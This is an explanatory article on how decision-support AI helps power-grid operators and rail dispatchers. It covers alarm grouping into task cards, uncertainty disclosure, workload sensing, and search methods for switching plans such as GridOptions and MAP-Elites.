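# Shared decisions between human operators and AI in power-grid and rail control rooms

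## Control-room work and the role of decision-support AI

Human operators constantly supervise power grids and railways from control rooms. In a grid control room, operators watch the flow of electricity over a high-voltage network and step in when a line carries too much. They work for a transmission system operator (TSO), such as TenneT in the Netherlands, RTE in France or Swissgrid in Switzerland. In a rail control room, dispatchers follow the trains and change their order, route or timing when the timetable breaks down. Both grid operators and rail dispatchers must choose among imperfect measures before a deadline, and grid companies, railways and research institutes are now building AI systems to help them choose. Some of these systems only give advice. Others support co-decision, in which the operator can respond to the software and the two shape the decision together, with a stated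 rule about who has the last word.

### A grid operator's shift

For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight operators over two half-shifts in the room that runs TenneT's 110 and 150 kilovolt network. This was one room over roughly one working day, so some details will differ elsewhere. Every desk faces a wall of shared displays showing network maps, line loads, incoming alarms, electricity prices and a rain radar. Each operator also has six screens of their own. Regional operators each look after one area and spend much of the day on planned maintenance. A senior operator sits in the middle and handles the difficult overloads.

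The operators monitor the grid actively, forming a theory about what it is doing and then testing that theory with different tools. If prices are about to fall, for instance, producers may cut their output, and a predicted overload may disappear without intervention.

When an overload on a power line doesn't clear on its own, operators usually respond by switching, which means opening or closing connections in a substation. This changes the paths available to the current, and the power spreads over the new paths according to their impedance (roughly, their electrical resistance). If switching falls short, operators turn to redispatch, which means changing the output of power plants. Redispatch costs money because producers want compensation, and it takes time because someone has to contact them. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) also lists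 battery storage and small cuts in consumption as options.

Operators do much of this work by phone. They call producers, regional network companies and maintenance crews, and even a routine switching step requires talking to the people on site, who may be working beside the equipment. How much an operator can demand depends on the official state of the grid. In the normal state, operators postpone maintenance that would cause problems they could not resolve. In the alert state, they ask producers to reduce output and can offer to buy out those who refuse. In an emergency or a blackout, they give orders that the plants have no right to decline.

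### Congestion, remedial actions and the N−1 rule

A line or transformer is congested when it carries, or is forecast to carry, more power than its limit. Viebahn (2025) notes that congestion can set off cascading failures. A step that relieves congestion is called a remedial action. Operators also look for congestion that does not exist yet, because the N−1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

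Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts and are carrying 60. If one fails, its 60 megawatts shift to the other, which then carries 120, or 20 percent over its limit. The pair therefore breaks the N−1 rule even while both lines are working within their limits. To comply, the operator has to reduce the total to 100 megawatts, for example by switching a connection so that 20 megawatts take another route, or by having a plant on the sending side produce 20 megawatts less while a plant on the receiving side makes up the difference.

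According to Koster, TenneT's operators sometimes relax the rule in practice and let the N−1 loading run to between 100 and 120 percent for a while, which in this example means 50 to 60 megawatts on each line. They accept that certain failures during that time would cause an overload. Overhead lines allow more of this than underground cables, which cool poorly.

In one event during the observation, the loading of a branch (a line or transformer) rose to 110 percent. The operator waited, scanned the network map for nearby equipment that could take some of the load, and checked the forecast, which showed no congestion. At 120 percent, alarms confirmed the problem. The operator worked out two ways to reroute the power, simulated both and found neither good enough. Redispatch would take too long, and forcing a plant to shut down looked too risky. The remaining option was to isolate a section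 of the network, which cleared the overload but left the network temporarily without N−1 security.

With that stopgap in place, the operator looked for a lasting fix for a surplus of 50 megawatts, which required redispatch requests to two producers. Meanwhile, the cause became clear. A facility that had declared an output of 0 megawatts was producing 70. Both figures were already in the control room's software, but the operator had to find and compare them.

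Redispatch dropped out early in that sequence because of its lead time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define a "last time to decide" for every action as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overheating line will disconnect automatically at 14:00. If a plant needs 45 minutes to reduce its output, the operator must call the plant by 13:15. A switching step that takes five minutes stays available until 13:55. An operator who waits for better information therefore loses the slowest options first.

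### A rail dispatcher's shift

A rail dispatcher works from a plan that gives each train's expected place and time. *We're Doing This Together* (Cort, 2020) describes Swedish traffic controllers, each responsible for a fixed area and all the trains in it. They monitor traffic constantly, set points and signals to carry out the plan, and revise it when delays make it impossible. A researcher at Uppsala University describes the rooms as calm and full of screens, with phones ringing over quiet conversations. Information officers work alongside the controllers.

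A dispatcher can change a train's speed, path or platform, or hold it so that another goes first. The consequences are harder to identify than the measures themselves. Holding a freight train for a late express may help the express but make the freight train miss its slot at the next junction and delay another train there. According to Mussi and colleagues, the time available is minutes after an accident or technical failure, and minutes to a few hours for something like a temporary obstruction. The dispatcher has to involve the people who run the trains, those who maintain the track and sometimes other transport operators. On American freight lines, where one dispatcher may cover hundreds of miles, the dispatcher's tasks also include giving maintenance crews time on the track, according to the industry association AAR.

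*The human factor in the context of digitalised railways* describes a gradual move from station dispatchers, who handle one station, to line dispatchers, who control several remotely.

### Why more screens stopped helping

Control rooms have long dealt with new problems by adding an application, and usually a screen. Marot and colleagues at RTE argue that this was manageable up to about ten applications, but that beyond that, operators spend their attention on linking displays that were not designed to work together. RTE's researchers expect the volume of relevant data to grow 100 to 1,000 times as the grid becomes less predictable.

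Wind and solar power are the main reason, because their output follows the weather, so flows change faster and the usual remedies stop working. In Germany, grid expansion has also fallen behind the growth of renewables, and operators pay for redispatch to keep the network N−1 secure (Lindner, 2026). Forecasts are of limited help. Those in the TenneT control room came out every one to three hours and did not include the cause of the congestion they predicted.

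More information can get in the way. During an overload, the operators Koster observed sometimes watched a single bar chart of line loadings and ignored everything else. Another alarm would not have helped them with the harder task of deciding what to do. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that operators underuse switching, although it is cheap, because there are too many combinations. Twenty connections that can each be open or closed allow more than a million configurations.

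On the railways, the pressure comes from denser traffic on larger networks. In a conference presentation, Deutsche Bahn (2024) said that at some point a dispatcher can no longer keep track of everything or calculate the effect of every decision. Frequentis (2025), which sells control-room systems, found in one railway study that staff monitored too many screens at once and that exceptions such as late trains outweighed planned work by 80 to 20. The company has an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

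### Alarms, advice and two-way assistance

People use "decision support" for software of very different kinds. The two lines from the earlier example help to separate them.

An alarm system compares measurements or simulated values with limits. It would flag that losing one line pushes the loading on the other to 120 percent, and leave the operator to decide how to respond. An optimiser searches the possible actions and proposes one or more, such as two switching steps that bring the loading under 100 percent. The operator can accept a proposal or ignore it. TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends switching actions up to a day ahead, is an optimiser of this kind. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, call its help one-way because information passes only from the software to the operator.

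Suppose the operator knows that a crew is working in the substation where the optimiser proposes switching. With a one-way tool, the operator can only reject the proposal and go back to searching by hand. A bidirectional assistant uses the operator's objection to change what it does next, ruling out the substation and searching again.

An assistant can use an operator's input in two ways. It can apply a constraint to the next calculation and then discard it, or it can keep what it receives and behave differently next week, which is closer to learning. Marot and colleagues want both, and they also want the assistant to take the initiative, for instance by requesting clarification when a command is ambiguous. The first use is much easier to check, since an engineer can rerun the same calculation with the same constraint. The second is harder because an assistant that has learned from hundreds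 of corrections no longer behaves like the version that passed its tests.

A chat window does not show whether a tool lets operators share in decisions. EPRI (2026), the American electric power research institute, offers an alarm tool called aLLarMa that answers questions in plain English. EPRI describes it as improving access to alarms and network data, and nothing in the description suggests that an operator can correct a plan.

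Two-way exchange also takes time, which operators have little of in an emergency. RTE's researchers warn against help that interrupts, citing Microsoft's old Office assistant, Clippy. They recommend that an assistant become briefer and easier to dismiss when the grid is under strain.

### From RTE's proposal to AI4REALNET

In a 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues set out much of the programme that later projects took up. They reject a fully autonomous grid, arguing that only people can reasonably carry responsibility for such a system today. They propose an assistant that helps with some of the operator's tasks while still developing the operator's skills. Keeping operators skilled addresses an old worry, known as the "ironies of automation", that people who leave routine work to a machine lose the practice they need when it fails. The assistant's interface, called "hypervision", would replace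 many separate alarm screens with a ranked list of tasks.

RTE was also a partner in the French CAB project (Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant), with the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation and the research institute IRT SystemX. The partners assumed that pilots and grid operators need much the same kind of help. The project produced InteractiveAI, an open-source platform that companies can use to build their own assistants with their own AI modules. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) reports four technology transfers, with RTE and Orange among the recipients. A transfer means only that a partner has received the technology, and operators may not yet be using it on shift.

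InteractiveAI then became the technical base of AI4REALNET, an EU- and Swiss-funded project covering power grids, railways and air traffic. Participants include TenneT, RTE, Deutsche Bahn, the Swiss railway SBB and the air traffic organisation NAV Portugal. Mussi and colleagues report that specialists from these organisations compared scenarios in a joint workshop and found the sectors' decisions much alike. They all involved many possible actions, conflicting goals, uncertain forecasts and coordination among several parties.

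AI4REALNET's aims go further than RTE's original idea. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official progress report up to September 2025, lists three levels of control: full human control, "co-learning" between people and AI, and trustworthy full control by AI. The last level was outside the 2020 paper's goals. For now, the project tests its methods in simulators, one for each sector, with 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures.

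### Tools in use and tools on trial

There seems to be no official count of AI assistants in control rooms. A rough count from public accounts between 2023 and 2026 is three AI advisory tools in operational use and at least five systems still in research or testing.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions, one of the three, the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a TSO control room. One co-author works at TenneT, and Koster found the tool still at an early stage of development, so "operational use" may overstate its status. Deutsche Bahn's rail dispatching tool was already running on the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich suburban networks when Pitane Blue (2023), a trade news site, reported on it.

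The newest is at the California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, described it as a pilot for planning maintenance outages, and by 2026 it was in production. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that its language-model agents check more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and gives processing times but no error rates. The agents also do planning work with hours to spare, unlike the response to an overload at 120 percent.

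The trial systems include aLLarMa and the demonstrators built on InteractiveAI. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have tested GridMind, a conversational assistant, on standard grid models. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes its software, which lets language models run grid simulations, as a first step and a testbed. The research system in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) used measurements from the Greek grid operator and public data services. Britain's system operator, NESO, reviewed tools that optimise switching and found that they were used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, partly because their interfaces were too basic for operators.

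None of the accounts of the three deployed tools describes a tool that learns from operators' corrections as it runs. In California this is deliberate. The panel Khuhro reports on favoured using operators' feedback to decide what developers improve next, and advised against blindly updating a model in real time, because a control room needs results it can validate and reproduce. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not even reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted.

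## How the assistant describes the situation to the operator

To respond well to an alarm, an operator has to know what caused it, how serious it is and what will probably happen next. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. Operators now build it largely themselves, using many applications at once. An assistant can do part of that work beforehand and present the result as one problem.

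### Supervision and hypervision

Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*, recorded the eye movements of two operators on a training day at AEMO, which manages the power system in eastern and southern Australia. Each desk has seven screens, and the training scenarios involved 28 applications. When a line tripped (disconnected automatically) in one scenario, one operator spent two and a half minutes investigating the alarm, using four applications and ten windows and switching between them fourteen times. The other operator used a different mix of windows during the same period. Two people in a training room are too few to give a typical figure, but the recording shows what investigating an alarm can involve.

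Conventional supervision of this kind gives operators access to everything and leaves them to connect and prioritise it. Hypervision, RTE's proposed alternative, organises the screen around tasks instead of alarms. A task is a problem that someone has to resolve, along with the information needed to resolve it. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes each task as a digital card in a list ordered by priority. The old applications keep running in the background and supply the cards' contents. OperatorFabric is an existing platform for such cards. *Annual Review for OperatorFabric* (Bouvier, 2025) presents it as a way to avoid having many screens.

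Hypervision also directs the operator's attention to future problems. Software can create a card from a forecast, hours before any alarm would go off. Britain's system operator, NESO, has a similar aim. Its *Future Operator Console*, a research project that began in 2024, responds to the complaint that present displays encourage operators to react to problems instead of managing them ahead of time.

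### How software builds a task

The assistant first collects measurements, switch positions, forecasts and maintenance plans, which matter because a line that is out of service tomorrow changes the flows on the lines around it. It then checks for events. To find current events, it can compare measurements with limits. To find events in the coming hours, it has to feed the forecasts into a grid simulation, remove one element at a time as the N−1 rule requires, and look for overloads. A prototype by Koster and colleagues shows forecast congestion on a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead, with congested equipment in red and nearly congested equipment in yellow.

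The next step is to group alarms from the same event. One line trip can set off alarms from the breakers at both ends, from nearby voltage meters and from a second line that has picked up the load. A simple rule is to group alarms that arrive within a short time window. EPRI's *Control Room of the Future Stage 3 Final Report* includes alarm data with two sets of labels, one from an operator and one that software generated by time window. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the resulting method also searches for the most similar past event. CSIRO reports that at an earlier stage of the same Australian programme, the team developed its algorithms on 5.8 million synthetic alarms before testing them on real ones from AEMO.

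An assistant can also use the grid's layout to group alarms, since alarms from connected equipment are more likely to share a cause. EPRI designed its aLLarMa tool around a graph, a data structure of linked items, to show how alarms relate to network elements.

The assistant then has to estimate urgency, which depends on both severity and time. In the French CAB project, one software module rates the severity of each event (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering*, 2024). *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the American national laboratory NLR, describes an alarm tool called SEA-IT that combines a map with each alarm's priority and "action time".

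The last step is to put the task on the screen. In their 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues list what it should contain:

- the problem, its priority and the time left to deal with it
- the context needed to find the root cause, including what is already known
- recent events or tasks that may be related
- the people involved
- possible actions and their expected effect
- the decision, once someone has made it

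In the TenneT overload described earlier, the operator learned that a facility's undeclared output was the cause only after isolating part of the network. A card that showed the facility's declared and actual output next to the overload could have revealed the cause at the start and listed the producer to call.

In the 2022 design, a card begins with a preliminary diagnosis, which the software refines as new forecasts arrive. The card keeps its earlier versions so that operators can go back a step. All operators see the same card, which would help at shift changes, where Goodwin and colleagues found AEMO's staff relying on spoken summaries and personal notes.

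There is less agreement on how much the assistant should volunteer. Marot and colleagues want it to notify operators ahead of time. After workshops with operators, CAB's designers chose to have the assistant offer context and recommendations only when asked. That avoids interruptions, but an operator has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

### Two forecast incidents at 7:00

A scenario in the 2020 paper shows how hard it is to rank even two tasks. At 7:00, an operator starts monitoring a grid with two areas. The forecast shows a possible incident in area 2 at about 8:30 and another in area 1 at about 9:00. Area 2 has one preventive action, which has to be in place before the incident, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. For area 1, simulations have found three corrective actions, which would relieve the overloads after the incident causes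 them.

The paper gives no exact lead times. The ones below are invented to fit the scenario, on the assumption that the actions for area 1 must be ready by the time of the incident.

| Area | Forecast incident | Action | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8:30 | Preventive action | 85 minutes | 7:05 |
| 1 | 9:00 | Action A | 90 minutes | 7:30 |
| 1 | 9:00 | Action B | 45 minutes | 8:15 |
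| 1 | 9:00 | Action C | 10 minutes | 8:50 |

Area 2 comes first because its only action has the earliest deadline for starting. Its incident is also the earlier one, but that is a coincidence. If the preventive action took five minutes, the operator could start it as late as 8:25, and the first deadline would be 7:30, for action A. A list sorted by incident time would then put the tasks in the wrong order.

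The operator still has to decide whether to act on the first item in the list. Suppose the preventive action costs €20,000 and the overload would cost €200,000. On cost alone, the action is worth taking if the chance of the overload is above 10 percent. A card that reads "incident expected at 8:30" doesn't give that chance, which could be 5 percent or 50. Real decisions also involve safety and practical limits that are hard to put into euros.

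In area 1 the operator can wait. In the scenario, waiting turns out to be the best choice, because a last simulation at 8:00 shows that the problem has disappeared. Nobody can know this at 7:00, but the operator can know that a new simulation is due at 8:00 and that waiting for it rules out action A and leaves B and C available. The card should therefore show when the next forecast arrives and which actions will still be available then.

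The two tasks may also affect each other. The preventive action in area 2 could leave area 1 less secure, and area 1 may have a new maintenance outage that the simulation does not yet include. To rank the tasks properly, the operator needs a simulation of area 1 with the action in area 2 already applied. Marot and colleagues deliberately offer no solution and use the example to show that such trade-offs come up even in simple cases.

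### What the assistant should disclose

A tidy card can make an uncertain forecast look reliable. Marot and colleagues want the assistant to show its uncertainty together with the probable cause, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast, because the cause affects what the operator should do. If a measurement is missing, someone can phone the substation, but if the wind is hard to predict, it may be better to wait for the next forecast.

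The age of the data is the easiest thing to disclose. When forecasts come out hours apart, as they do at TenneT, the operator can be looking at a prediction made before an event that has since made it wrong. The prototype by Koster and colleagues has menus for choosing a forecast by source and creation time.

Missing measurements can mislead operators because a failed data link may look like a failed grid. In NLR's demonstration of SEA-IT, lines at many substations appear to be down, but the tool reports that no measurements are coming in and suggests resetting the link. An operator who trusted the display might start responding to a blackout that had not happened. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a later presentation of the same tool, describes it as running on an on-premise AI model, so a utility would not have to send its alarm data to an outside provider.

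Forecasts can also disagree with each other. Koster and colleagues describe a day-ahead case with four forecasts that all predict congestion but differ on where and how severe it will be. Averaging them can hide an overload. If two forecasts put a line at 130 percent of its limit and two put it at 60, the average is 95 percent, which is within the limit. The operator needs to see the separate forecasts, or at least the range. Further ahead, less detail may be more useful. Marot and colleagues suggest that when the wind is volatile, an operator could ask to follow the steadier regional totals and let the assistant switch to finer forecasts as the time approaches.

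The limits of the grid model are the hardest to disclose. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that operators need a mental model of what the assistant can and cannot do, and their framework includes a separate function that monitors the AI's behaviour for anomalies. They also cite an earlier design in which the software alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low. All of this depends on the software detecting some sign that it might be wrong. If nobody has entered a maintenance outage, the simulation treats the line as available and may report high confidence. Comparing the model with independent measurements catches some of these errors, as it would have done with the facility at TenneT, but it cannot reveal an unrecorded outage that starts tomorrow.

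There is also little agreed practice for displaying any of this on a screen. NESO's project scheduled its guidance on missing data and uncertainty for late 2025.

### Sensing the operator's workload

Even an accurate card can arrive at a bad moment, so Marot and colleagues want the assistant to consider the operator's current task and mental availability before interrupting. CAB's design includes a module that estimates cognitive workload by combining physiological signals, though Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it. The 2022 hypervision paper suggests that biosensors, or even a brain-computer interface, could track workload and stress so that the software can adjust how much support it gives.

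Aviation researchers have studied the idea for longer. *Digital assistant in Aviation* reviews systems for pilots and air traffic controllers, including some that monitor the user's body and adjust the level of automation. However, *Windows into the mind* (Hamann and Carstengerdes, 2026) reports that no assistance system in aircraft today adapts to the pilot's state.

Their own work at the German aerospace centre DLR helps to explain why. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, and a method that uses light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood supply. In one experiment, 35 people did a flight-related memory task at four levels of difficulty for about 45 minutes. In another, participants did a moderately difficult version for 90 minutes, so that they became tired while the workload stayed the same. Together, the two methods could distinguish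 all four levels of workload. But the EEG signals from the front of the brain that rose with workload also rose with fatigue, and it was unclear whether the light-based method could tell the two apart.

Confusing overload with fatigue is a serious problem for an assistant, because an overloaded operator may need fewer messages, while a tired one may need a prompt or a break. Hamann and Carstengerdes cite research suggesting that the effects of the two states can cancel out in one EEG signal, so someone who is both tired and overloaded might look normal.

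Other laboratory studies that combined the two methods identified changes in workload with 49 to more than 80 percent accuracy. Even 80 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms in a quiet control room. Suppose an operator is overloaded during 5 of every 100 checks, and the sensor is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. It would catch 4 of the 5 overloads and raise 19 false alarms in the other 95 checks, so only about one warning in six would be correct. Hamann and Carstengerdes expect false alarms to reduce users' trust quickly. They think that coarse measurements may be enough for a system that only informs people about their state, but that a system that takes over tasks needs far better ones.

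They recommend adding context, such as the time on duty or current equipment failures. A control room already has much of this information. The number of open tasks, recent alarms and phone calls would give a rough estimate of workload without attaching sensors to the operator.

That would also avoid some of the privacy problem. An employer could use a minute-by-minute record of stress to judge performance or assign shifts, and employees may find it hard to refuse the sensors. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues do not specify who may see the signals or how long the system keeps them. Some sensors also record the room. The eye-tracking glasses used at AEMO film whatever is on the screens, and Goodwin and colleagues made no digital recordings in the live control room because its data are confidential.

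### Wrong groups, hidden alarms and bad rankings

Grouping alarms by time can fail in two ways. If two unrelated lines trip within the same minute, the software may merge them into one event, and the operator may fix one fault and overlook the other. If one fault spreads slowly, its later alarms fall outside the time window and appear as new events, which hides the common cause.

Alarms can also disappear because someone silenced them. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) describes a particle accelerator where operators bypass some alarms to suit the current experiment and have to remember which ones. One operator forgot a bypassed alarm until an irregularity in the system reminded them. Such lapses usually cause minor delays but can interrupt the beam. The guide recommends that software track these special settings. This is more pressing with hypervision,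 because the operator may never look at the individual alarms grouped into a card.

A wrong lead time or forecast can cause a bad ranking, as can sorting by the wrong quantity. Marot and colleagues foresee this, so their design lets operators create, edit and reorder tasks. Over time, these changes should correct biases in the automatic ranking.

Reordering the cards works for errors the operator can see. If the card for area 1 shows a lead time of 90 minutes and the operator knows that the plant needs two hours, they can move the card up the list in seconds. A wrongly merged event is harder to fix, because reordering moves the whole card. The operator must be able to open the card, see the original alarms and split them.

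Reordering the cards doesn't help when a problem has no card. The operator could create one, but only after learning of the problem some other way. The software wouldn't learn from the omission either, because a record of how operators rearranged their cards contains nothing about cards that never appeared.

Operators therefore need a view of the grid that does not depend on what the assistant selects. The AEMO recordings suggest they would use it. During a scenario of about an hour, one operator spent roughly six minutes looking at the single-line diagram, a schematic map of the network. These short glances were spread over the hour and together covered nearly the whole region. An operator who scans the network this way might notice an overload that the software missed, provided the diagram stays on the screen beside the task list.

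## How the assistant presents possible actions

The cheapest way to fix a grid problem is often to change the grid's topology, the pattern of open and closed connections, but there are too many patterns for operators to try by hand. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, counted them for a part of the Dutch grid with seven controllable substations. Changing one substation gives about 200 valid topologies, changing two gives about 15,000, and changing three gives about 600,000. At one second per simulation, checking 600,000 would take a week, and the results would cover only a single moment of the day. An assistant therefore needs a much faster calculation and a way to reduce thousands of workable options to a list that a person can read.

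### From forecasts to switching plans

TenneT's GridOptions gives operators a set of plans for the following day, each of which specifies the grid topology for every time step. The first version, which Viebahn and colleagues described in 2024, covers nine substations in a 110-kilovolt area with a growing number of solar parks. Operators check the next day's security in the evening and can wait about an hour for results.

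The switching takes place at busbars, the conductors in a substation to which the lines connect. A switch called a coupler normally joins a substation's busbars. Opening it splits the substation into two separate nodes. GridOptions builds its plans in six steps:

1. It loads the grid model and the forecasts of generation and consumption.
2. It calculates the line loadings for every allowed topology at every time step, with all equipment in service and after each single failure. For speed it uses a "DC" load flow, a linear approximation that ignores losses and voltage differences. An allowed topology has at most three open couplers and leaves no part of the grid cut off after a failure.
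3. It discards most of the topologies. It first keeps the one that stays within limits for the longest part of the day. It then finds the time step with the fewest surviving topologies, adds the longest-lasting one that covers it, and repeats until every time step has enough.
4. It links topologies into plans. Each move from one time step to the next has a cost that combines line loading, switching and open couplers, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest route through the day. The software repeats this with many random sets of weights, so some plans favour low loading and others favour little switching. It also adds plans that keep one topology all day.
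5. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
6. It recalculates those plans with a full AC load flow, which includes voltage, in the same commercial simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one case, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion during several hours of the day. These are the developers' own early results, and they don't include a systematic count over many days.

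### Pareto dominance and quality-diversity search

A plan that removes more overload usually needs more switching, so there is rarely a single best plan. Some plans are still clearly worse than others. One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto front.

Here is an invented example with four plans for one overloaded line and two substations, North and South.

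| Plan | Substations used | Switching steps | Remaining overload | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 30 MW | yes |
| B | North | 2 | 10 MW | yes |
| C | South | 3 | 12 MW | no, B dominates it |
| D | North and South | 5 | 0 MW | yes |

The choice between A, B and D depends on how much overload an operator would accept to avoid a switching step. Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error. If one step counts as much as 1 MW of overload, D has the lowest total, 5. At 5 MW per step, B has the lowest total, 20. At 20 MW per step, doing nothing is best. GridOptions therefore tries many sets of weights.

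However, weighting can miss plans on the Pareto front. If B left 20 MW of overload instead of 10, it would still be on the front, but no weight would rank it first. It would beat A only if a step counted for less than 5 MW, and D only if a step counted for more than 6.7 MW. GridOptions recovers some of these compromises by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights, and its developers intend to replace the method with a better one.

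Showing only the Pareto front can also leave out a plan the operator needs, such as Plan C. If a maintenance crew is working in North, B and D are unavailable, and C is the only plan left that relieves the line. A filter that kept only the front would have removed it. Quality-diversity search avoids this by grouping plans by how they work and keeping the best in each group. GridOptions groups them by the substations they use and the timing of the switching. An operator who knows about the crew can then pick C without waiting for a new search.

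### What a search can miss

Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, calculated the complete Pareto front for one badly congested day on part of the Dutch grid. The four objectives were the worst N−1 loading, the number of open couplers, the number of topology changes and the time away from the normal topology. Almost 164 million plans were on the front, but they had only 83 different combinations of scores, an average of about two million plans per combination. Plans with the same scores can only be told apart by other differences, such as which substations they use.

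The team then planned the same day with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans through random changes and recombination. The best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs. None of its plans brought the worst N−1 loading below 100 percent, although other plans did, some with only one topology change during the day. An operator who saw only this list could have concluded that switching would not solve the problem and paid for redispatch. The comparison covers one day and does not include GridOptions, but it shows that a varied list of plausible plans can still omit the most important ones.

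Exact calculation takes under three minutes here, once software has worked out the loadings for all the topologies. On larger grids, that preparation becomes the obstacle. ToOp, a tool from Elia Group, which owns grid companies in Belgium and Germany, therefore uses a fast quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) divides the possible topologies into 552 cells, according to how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move. The algorithm makes random changes to existing topologies and tests the results. A new topology replaces the one in its cell only if it scores better, mainly by leaving less overload. In one test, the software evaluated 768,064 topologies in three minutes.

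The whole process, including loading the data and checking the results, takes less than 15 minutes. German operators have about 45 minutes for this part of their planning, and Belgian operators aim for less than 30. Both need time to review the proposals.

A varied list can let operators choose a simpler action that works almost as well as the best one. In one test case, the grid started with 2,637 MW of overload, summed over its lines. The best topology reduced this to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another reduced it to 918 MW with the two disconnections alone. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler one, because a difference of 13 MW is barely larger than a typical forecast error. A tool that returned only the best-scoring topology would have proposed two substation splits for almost no further reduction in overload.

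On the same grid, only 16.9 percent of the candidates from the fast calculation passed the full AC check. Some failed because the overload was worse than before, and others because the AC calculation found no stable solution. ToOp leaves it to the operators to check the remaining candidates for short-circuit currents and dynamic stability.

A search can also be set up to optimize the wrong thing. In *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (2026), Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues ran ToOp's algorithm on two standard test grids and calculated what redispatch would cost afterwards. The topology with the least overload often made redispatch more expensive than it would have been on the unchanged grid. On the smaller grid, the search results often included another topology that saved money, but on the larger one, none of the topologies from the overload-based searches did. Searches that included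 redispatch in the score did better. The simulations left out N−1 security, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real grids. Still, operators who want to save money should see an estimated redispatch cost beside the remaining overload.

### The list on the operator's screen

The GridOptions dashboard is a table of plans with a column for each time step of the day. For each plan it shows the highest line loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The table also includes the default plan, with every coupler closed, because operators prefer it whenever it is safe.

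Operators can sort and filter the plans, then open one to see the loading after each possible failure in a given hour. They can also inspect the changed switch positions, drawn in the style of their main control software. The design calls for a label on equipment that nobody can switch remotely, because a plan that requires a trip to a substation takes longer to carry out.

In its first deployment, GridOptions used a fixed shortlist of plans, which Viebahn and colleagues would update about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. Each evening the software only recalculated how the listed plans would perform the next day. Generating new plans every evening took too long, and the team also worried about overloading operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. A fixed list lets operators get to know the plans, but on an unusual day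 the best plan may not be on it.

### Evidence for and against each option

Much decision-support software gives one answer and explains it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the wrong format for many important decisions. People often ignore recommendations, or follow them even when they are wrong. Developers hoped that explanations would help, but in several experiments people paid little attention to them, and sometimes relied even more on wrong answers. Explanations also give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so someone with a different idea gets no help in testing it.

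Miller's alternative is evaluative AI. The software may narrow down the options, but it does not have to pick one. The user chooses which options to examine, and the software provides evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion. The software reduces seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor can see which symptoms fit each one and which do not.

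Miller argues that this matches how experts think. They quickly form an idea of what is happening and then test it, much as TenneT's operators do when they watch the grid. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a longer list of options will not help much by itself, and that the operator also needs to see what is wrong with the plan they already favour.

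Leyli-abadi and colleagues present GridOptions as an application of evaluative AI, and it partly is. A red cell is evidence against a plan, and operators can compare any two plans in the table. But Miller's argument depends on users being able to test their own ideas, and GridOptions operators choose from plans that the software has found. The developers' list of later extensions included letting operators run their own load-flow calculations in the dashboard. The evidence is also limited to what the simulation calculates, so the table doesn't show, for example, that a crew is working in the substation.

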